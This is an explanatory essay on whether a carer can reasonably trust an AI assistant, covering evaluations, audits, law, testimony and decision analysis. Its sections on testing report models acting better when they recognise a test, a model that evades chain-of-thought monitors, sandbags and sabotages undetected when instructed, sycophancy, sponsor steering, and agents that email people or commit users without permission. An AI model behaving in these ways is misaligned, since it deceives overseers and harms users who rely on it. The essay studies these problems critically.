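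Maria has less access than the team that failed. She can't change the assistant's standing instructions, she doesn't have three days to investigate, and she has no reason to think anything is wrong. Her failure to notice a hidden aim is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant doesn't have one. An outside test deserves more trust if the testers had the model's weights and training data, so a report on an assistant should state what access the testers had.

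### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Manzini and colleagues mention the scandal as an example of a company betraying its customers. A language model might also learn to behave better during tests, even if no one intended it to.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. In one model, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made the models more likely to say that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

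The researchers could see these remarks because the models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, has been one of the best ways to notice problems that don't show in the final answer, but it may become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught.

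OpenAI obtained most of these results by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when told to, but not whether it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were more worried about the precedent. Astra's design can make reasoning harder to follow, and they feared that other companies would take the approach further, until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all.

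Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting where it took place. Ordinary tests would have this weakness even if models could never recognise them.

### What developers report about their own models

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model. This document can run to several hundred pages and describes the model and the tests it went through. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no new concerning properties. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk.

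"Alignment risk" here means roughly the danger that a model will cause serious harm by acting against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Even if the verdict is right, the model could still give poor advice about tablets. The verdict also relies partly on the one for Fable 5, so if the tests missed something in the older model, they might miss it in the newer one too. A card also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about two months later, and an app may not tell Maria which model it uses.

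OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the authority people give it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It may have received fewer flags because it misbehaved less, which is the obvious explanation, or because it revealed less in its written reasoning. The result is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for a model that was easier to monitor.

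OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the bad news alongside the good, but its decision about the next model is better evidence that it takes its tests seriously. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company loses money and publicity by giving up a release, but not by writing a favourable report. Still, OpenAI designed the tests and made the decision without users having a say in either, and users cannot know how close any earlier model came to the same result.

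A competitor has less reason to be lenient. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published their findings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic concluded that both companies' models were sycophantic to some degree. This was one of the few outside checks for a harm Maria might suffer, and she could have read the results, but it took place only because both companies agreed to it.

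### Does the assistant do only what the user agreed to?

Assistants increasingly act for users as well as advise them. If Maria asks hers to find out what six agencies charge, it might email them her father's diagnosis or pay one of them a deposit. Testers can catch this kind of failure by checking what the assistant sent and bought, without having to guess its aims.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on errands in a simulated world of invented businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines. Some errands contained a trap. For example, a user might write "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved for sending, and the assistant should have asked the user before emailing Dana. Each trap had a matching errand in which going ahead was right, so an assistant could not do well by refusing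 everything.

Three models with only basic instructions overstepped in 25 to 41 per cent of the trap runs. They contacted people without permission, revealed private details, made commitments the user had not approved or claimed things they didn't know. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the three, overstepping in 43 of 174 runs. Fo, an assistant that adds its own instructions and safeguards to a model, overstepped in 10 of 172. The researchers read through the violations and counted 15 to 34 clear harms for each of the three models and none for Fo.

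All the researchers work for Wajo, the company that makes Fo. They wrote the traps, the safeguards and the scoring rules, so Fo's safeguards may suit these traps better than situations other people would invent. They took precautions, such as choosing their main comparison before they ran the tests, and they reported some faults in their own product. Fo was slightly less likely than the other models to go ahead when it should have, and its privacy filter often removed details the user had asked it to share. Until somebody else repeats the test, it is better evidence that assistants overstep than that Fo rarely does. Outsiders would struggle to run the same test on Fo's main rivals, because the rivals' makers provide no way to connect them to a simulated world.

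Fo's safeguards mostly left the underlying model's tendencies unchanged. The model still decided to send many of the same unrequested emails, but a separate check held them until the user answered. So Fo would protect Maria's father's diagnosis without having the trained disposition that is one sense of good faith. However, no safeguard covered accepting meetings in the user's name, and Fo accepted them as readily as it did with its safeguards off.

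### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers see a model only shortly before its release or afterward. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which they could not learn by questioning the model.

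Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now have desks and company equipment there. They cannot see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they generally cannot see details of how the models are built. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require the removal of passages only if they fall into narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

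Other evaluators have weaker rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favorable report from one of them is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavorable one.

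Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can tell the public what it thinks, but Anthropic could ignore it or end the arrangement.

Evaluators may also have financial ties to the companies they assess. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter stating that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be one of its evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and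 Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Accenture may evaluate Anthropic honestly, but it has a reason not to upset a valuable partner. The auditors of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting, had also earned large consulting fees from it.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

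Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Readers can't tell from these statements who is right, but employees who believe the two men will probably tell evaluators less.

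Maria will be able to read METR's reports, but she is unlikely to find much in them about her father's tablets, because METR assesses the risks of the models and the company's practices as a whole. The rule that protects customers' data keeps METR from reading the conversations in which individual users came to harm. METR could still discover something that matters to her if it looked, such as a change in training that made the model more flattering.

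### The White House accord

On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord extends part of Anthropic's pledge to companies that had promised less. But it is voluntary, and President Trump has praised the industry for policing itself.

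The auditors will see what each company agrees to show them. Tom's Guide notes that the companies also keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what the public hears. An auditor could in principle examine flattery or paid recommendations, since both are relevant to whether a system does what its users intend. Maria has no right to demand such an audit and no assurance that she would see the findings. She could at least ask her provider who audits it and whether the auditor may publish without permission.

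### What the law adds

In the European Union, the checks no longer depend on companies' consent. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

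The strictest duties apply to the most capable models and concern "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. The code of practice that accompanies the law includes harmful manipulation among these risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and help in making weapons. A model that steered millions of people towards bad choices could therefore fall within the AI Office's remit, but one dangerous answer about two medicines almost certainly wouldn't.

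Much of what the AI Office learns will stay confidential. Providers must give the office technical documentation on request and give certain information to firms that build on their models, but they don't have to give users most of it. Those firms can complain to the office about a provider, while someone like Maria would normally complain to a national authority. She would hear of a recall or a large fine, but if she heard nothing, she couldn't tell whether the office had found her assistant sound or had never examined it.

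Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which goes further than a voluntary promise because a company can't drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. How much an audit law helps users depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor must examine and how much of the report is made public. State laws on advanced AI have so far concentrated on disasters. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in one incident. An auditor could thoroughly check that a company had followed such a plan without checking whether its assistant asks about kidney disease.

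O'Neill would want people to ask who is doing the checking, and they can find out from California's registry of AI auditors. The registry is more like the register of doctors than the inspection of hospitals. A family could check a public registry for an auditor named in a company's publicity, but they would need the audit itself to learn anything about the assistant. None of these laws imposes a fiduciary's duty of loyalty on providers, so an assistant could pass every check the laws require and still put its provider's interests before Maria's.

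### Checking for harm to one person

Some researchers do study harm to individual users. Anthropic has set up a $5 million programme to fund independent research into how AI affects users' well-being. The researchers will publish their tests for any developer to use. Anthropic chooses which researchers to fund, but outsiders will be able to inspect the tests and run them on Anthropic's models.

A consumer organisation or a carers' charity could do the same, as consumer magazines do with car seats. It could have carers ask about medicines in their own words, describe a quarrel to the assistant from each side to see whether it flatters, and check the agencies it lists against inspection ratings. It would have to test the finished app as well as the model, and repeat the tests after each major update. These tests would probably miss a well-hidden aim, as the team without the training data did.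 But Maria could read the results in a few minutes, see who ran the tests, and try one or two of the questions herself.

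## Is reliance reasonable when the user has no better option?

Maria needs a home-care agency by the end of the month, and no consumer organisation has tested the assistant she uses. She has to decide whether to use it for this search, whether to believe its answers and whether to trust it, and she can reasonably decide differently on each. Using a poor source makes sense if every other source is worse. Believing an answer makes sense if there is evidence that it is true, and trusting the assistant also requires evidence of good faith.

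### Relying without trusting

People may still have no choice but to buy from the local shop after someone has poisoned food there. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who have to rely on someone they distrust try to keep that person at as safe a distance as possible. Maria could do this by asking the assistant for names of agencies without giving it her father's medical history or letting it sign anything.

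Pamela Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, explains why a lack of options cannot justify trust. Suppose a woman agrees to meet a colleague for dinner, then hears that his friends are holding a party that evening. She doubts that he will come but goes to the restaurant anyway. She has shown more trust than if she had stayed at home, yet he could fairly complain that she doubted him. Hieronymi calls what she did "entrusting". Full trust includes believing that the other person will do what they are trusted to do, and people cannot believe something just because the belief would be useful. The more she relies on the usefulness of trusting him as her reason to go, the less she trusts him.

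*Therapeutic trust* (2022) objects to treating entrusting as an inferior kind of trust. Hieronymi describes a person who tells a secret to someone she doubts, perhaps because she has no better alternative. Hieronymi thinks a betrayal would be less serious here because there was less trust to betray. The paper replies that a betrayal does not become worse just because the victim was irrationally certain it would never happen. That seems right, but it does not refute Hieronymi's point about reasons. If Maria has nobody else to ask, that gives her a reason to use the assistant but no evidence that its answers are true.

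### May Maria take the assistant's word for it?

Most of what people know about history, science and one another comes from what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony, and they disagree about what a listener needs before she may believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Tyler Burge and C. A. J. Coady are among those who think she has a presumptive right to believe what she is told unless she has good reason to doubt it. Elizabeth Fricker thinks an adult also needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Coady called views like Fricker's "reductionism". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that reductionists treat believing what one is told as similar to drawing an inference, which puts a relatively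 heavy burden on the listener.

Coady's side can point to a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows nothing about the stranger and very little about the town, but it seems reasonable for her to believe the answer. Coady also argues that nobody could check that people are generally reliable without relying on what other people say. Fricker can reply that a listener needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion, not about people in general. Her side's best example is an anonymous blogger on an obscure website. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt the blogger, but would be gullible to believe whatever the blogger writes.

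It is unclear whether the presumptive right extends to machines. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, describes Burge's version, under which a person may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks he can justify this without evidence of how often people tell the truth. Roughly, he argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that reason aims at truth. Graham raises three doubts about this argument even for human speakers. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid appealed instead to human nature, which he thought disposes people to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when not to believe them.

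Reid's argument does not apply to language models, because a model's fluency does not come from a natural disposition to tell the truth. Burge's argument applies only if fluent text from a model is a sign of a rational source. One could argue that models learn from people who mostly meant what they wrote, and that developers reward accurate answers, but these are facts about how a particular kind of system came to be reliable, so they are the positive evidence that Fricker asks for.

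Maria knows very little about how her assistant was trained, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to doubt it, just as the traveller has no reason to doubt the stranger merely because she doesn't know where the stranger went to school. Evidence that someone may have tampered with the source does give a reason for doubt. Suppose the traveller learns that some of the people outside the station earn commission from hotels. She can still believe their directions to the river, but she has reason to doubt their hotel recommendations. Similarly, if Maria has read that instructions hidden from users can make assistants favour sponsors, she has reason to doubt the assistant's ranking of agencies, though not its explanation of what "live-in care" means. An auditor's finding that no agency had paid could remove that doubt.

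Both sides would tell her to look for more evidence about the ranking of agencies. They would probably say the same about the tablets, because the medical trials give her a reason to doubt an assistant's advice even when nobody has paid for it. They disagree about small matters on which she has no evidence either way, such as whether "respite care" usually includes nights.

Some philosophers have proposed a compromise in which the speaker must be reliable, but the listener needs only enough evidence that it would not be irrational to believe the speaker. Maria could have that much evidence and still end up with an unjustified belief because the assistant was unreliable, and she might never find out.

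### Maria's decision in numbers

Maria can reasonably act on advice she is not sure of if it is likely enough to be right, given the stakes. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a good agency is worth 10 to her and a bad one −40, because a bad one could neglect her father for months before she realised. Her best alternative is an agency that a neighbour used years ago, which she values at 2. If the assistant's recommendation is right with probability *p*, following it is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40. This is at least 2 only if the assistant is right at least 84 per cent of the time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, following its advice is worth 5, so she should follow it.

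Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the company behind the app is steering her towards agencies that pay it. Steered advice is worth −6 on average, as it would be if it led her to a good agency 68 per cent of the time. The assistant's advice is then worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−6), or 1.7, so the neighbour's agency is slightly better.

Maria cannot know that the chance of steering is 30 per cent, or learn from a few months of use that the assistant is otherwise right 90 per cent of the time. But she can work out how likely steering would have to be to change her decision. The two options are equally good when the chance of steering is 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent. If she thinks the chance is clearly lower, she should use the assistant. If she thinks it is near 27 per cent, she will gain more by reducing the harm a mistake would do than by refining her estimate.

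She could, for example, look up the recommended agency's inspection report and ring a family that uses it. Suppose these checks take time worth 0.5 to her and expose half of the bad agencies without ruling out any good ones. If they expose the recommended agency as bad, she goes back to the neighbour's agency. She could also hire the recommended agency for a month's trial, which might reduce the loss from a bad choice from 40 to 15. Or she could hire it only for Sundays, when she visits her brother. A good agency would then be worth only 3 to her, but the loss from a bad one would be only 5, because she would see her father on the other six days and soon notice neglect. Her alternative for Sundays, a neighbour who looks in at lunchtime, is worth 0.5.

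The table includes the 30 per cent chance of steering, which brings the assistant's overall accuracy down to 83.4 per cent.

| What Maria does | Accuracy she needs | Value of relying on the assistant | Value of her alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires the agency at once | 84% | 1.7 | 2 |
| Checks the agency first | 74% | 4.7 | 2 |
| Hires it for a month's trial | 68% | 5.9 | 2 |
| Hires it for Sundays only | 69% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
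| Hires it at once, with no other agency to turn to | 60% | 1.7 | −10 |

All three precautions make the assistant worth using. With a month's trial, even advice she knew was steered would be as good as the neighbour's agency. A smaller stake helps only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain. If both were a tenth as large, she would still need advice that was right 84 per cent of the time.

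In the last row, Maria cannot turn to the neighbour's agency, and without help she would have to give up her job. Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is now good enough to act on, although the assistant is no better than before. She is also easier to exploit, because a provider that knew her situation could sell places on the list until its advice was right just 60 per cent of the time, and it would still be reasonable for her to use it.

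### Can trust make a provider trustworthy?

People sometimes trust someone in order to make that person more trustworthy. H. J. N. Horsburgh called this "therapeutic trust" in *The ethics of trust* (1960). Victoria McGeer's *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008) gives the example of parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house or the car. The parents know that the teenagers may abuse this trust, but hope that it will gradually make them more responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggests that this can work because people like to be well thought of and will behave well to keep someone's good opinion. McGeer objects that this fails if the trusted person realises that the truster is only counting on his vanity. She thinks that sincere hope works better because it shows him what he could become.

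The truster still needs some evidence. McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, says that if people cannot choose to trust, then even therapeutic trust requires some sign that the other person will prove trustworthy, though a small one may be enough. The truster can also take precautions. *Therapeutic trust* argues that a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager, because insurance limits the damage from a crash without making one less likely. Sending a minder along would be different. A month's trial with an agency is like the insurance. But if Maria looks for further evidence before believing the assistant, the check may be sensible, but she is no longer taking the assistant's word.

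Therapeutic trust, which means trusting someone in order to encourage them to be trustworthy, is unlikely to work on the assistant itself. If a user writes that she is counting on it, the reply may become more careful or just more solemn, but the underlying model does not change during the conversation. The company might later use her ratings in training, but that could make the next model more flattering.

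A company is a better candidate, since its employees can feel that they owe something to people who depend on them. But they cannot distinguish Maria's trust from her lack of alternatives, because she renews her subscription either way. An organisation such as a carers' charity could make the risk it was taking more visible by recommending an assistant to its members for a year, telling the company publicly what it expected in return, and withdrawing the recommendation if the company fell short. This would probably work more because the company wants to keep the charity's approval than because of the moral effect McGeer describes.

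Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, see little room for therapeutic trust in expert advice. Writing about public policy, they point out that no institution would consult an expert it thought unable or unwilling to give the advice it wanted. There is also little room for therapeutic trust in Maria's question about the tablets, because she needs a correct answer tonight, whereas the parents who lend the car can wait years for their child to become more responsible. If she trusted the assistant in order to improve the company behind it, and it let her down, her father would suffer even though he has never dealt with that company.

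### The power to take the assistant away

Even a provider that serves its users well can change or withdraw the service. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit later gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband allows her almost everything she wants. Pettit considers her unfree because everything she does depends on her husband's continued permission. Unlike Kittay, he counts unused power as domination.

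Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply that unused power limits a person's freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On their view, Maria loses little freedom to a provider that has good reasons to keep its service running. It is also unclear whether withdrawing a service counts as interference. A café does not dominate its regular customers just because it could close. But Pettit says a pharmacist interferes if he will sell an urgently needed medicine only at an extortionate price. The difference seems to be how badly the customer needs what is sold and whether she can get it elsewhere.

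In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role play, around the time Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users complained that their companion had become cold or turned into somebody else. The next month the company restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before February. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn the old one and think less of the new one. Users in the study felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

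OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. After protests it brought the model back within days for paying subscribers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

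Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai concludes that OpenAI's failure to give users a choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights. This study and the one on Replika show that some people suffer when a company changes a product they depend on. Neither can show how common such distress is, because people who join a campaign are likely to be more attached than most users.

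OpenAI may still have been right to retire the model. Flattery had already been a problem with GPT-4o, and people attached to a flattering assistant may be the ones it harms most. Pettit's theory requires that people subject to a power have some control over how it is used, but it does not require a company to run every old model forever. A provider could give users some control by committing to a minimum notice period, letting them take their records with them and setting up a body to hear their objections. Subscribers influenced OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August, but they had no right to be heard when it decided in January to retire the model.

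### How dependence grows

A user who could easily leave in the first month may find it much harder after a year. By then Maria's assistant has stored her father's diagnoses, the name of his consultant and the fact that he refuses to take large tablets. If she moves to another service, she has to enter all this again, and she may forget something. European data-protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. It does not cover conclusions the company has drawn from that data, so she might get her messages back without the profile that made them useful.

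She may also lose skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could turn cancerous in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. But if specialists can lose a skill within months, someone who has only just learned to read a medicine leaflet could lose hers too.

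Each of these changes makes Maria's alternative worse. Suppose its value falls from 2 to −5 over the year because she has lost touch with the pharmacist and no longer keeps her own notes. The accuracy she needs from the assistant then falls from 84 to 70 per cent. It is still reasonable for her to use the assistant, but the assistant has helped to create her need for it, which is the kind of harm Mackenzie calls pathogenic vulnerability. Maria can slow the process with little effort by keeping the list of medicines in a notebook and asking the pharmacist some of the questions she would otherwise type to the assistant.

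### What distrust costs people with nobody else to ask

Many people have only a poor alternative to an AI assistant. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant who ignores an assistant's advice about an eviction notice may have no lawyer to ask instead, and may miss the deadline to respond to the notice.

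Some evidence suggests that people use assistants because they lack a better option. Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues (2025) surveyed 499 American adults who had a mental health condition and used language models. Almost half had used the models for psychological support, and of these, 90 per cent gave ease of access as a reason and 70 per cent gave cost. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that people in poorly served rural areas of the United States send it nearly 600,000 messages about health each week. OpenAI has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a remedy for poor access to care, and its figures do not show how many of these people would otherwise have seen a doctor, since some may prefer to ask at night.

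Even well-founded distrust can do great harm. In a study that ran from 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men near Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis while leading them to believe they were being treated. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimate that news of the study made Black men more distrustful of doctors and less likely to see them, and that it shortened the life expectancy of 45-year-old Black men by up to a year and a half. These estimates depend mainly on comparing men who lived at different distances from Tuskegee, so they may include the effects of other regional differences. Black men had good reason to distrust the health service, but many would have been better off if they had still seen a doctor about chest pain.

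A similar policy would suit someone who has no professional to ask and no reason to think that her assistant acts in good faith. She can use the assistant if she first makes sure that the alternative is worse, and then checks whatever she can. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used their ordinary methods did at least as well as those who used a language model. In England, Maria could also ring the health service's free advice line at eleven at night, when the assistant may seem like her only option. The tenant can ask the assistant to explain the eviction notice in plain words, then look for the deadline on the notice and ring the court in the morning to confirm it.
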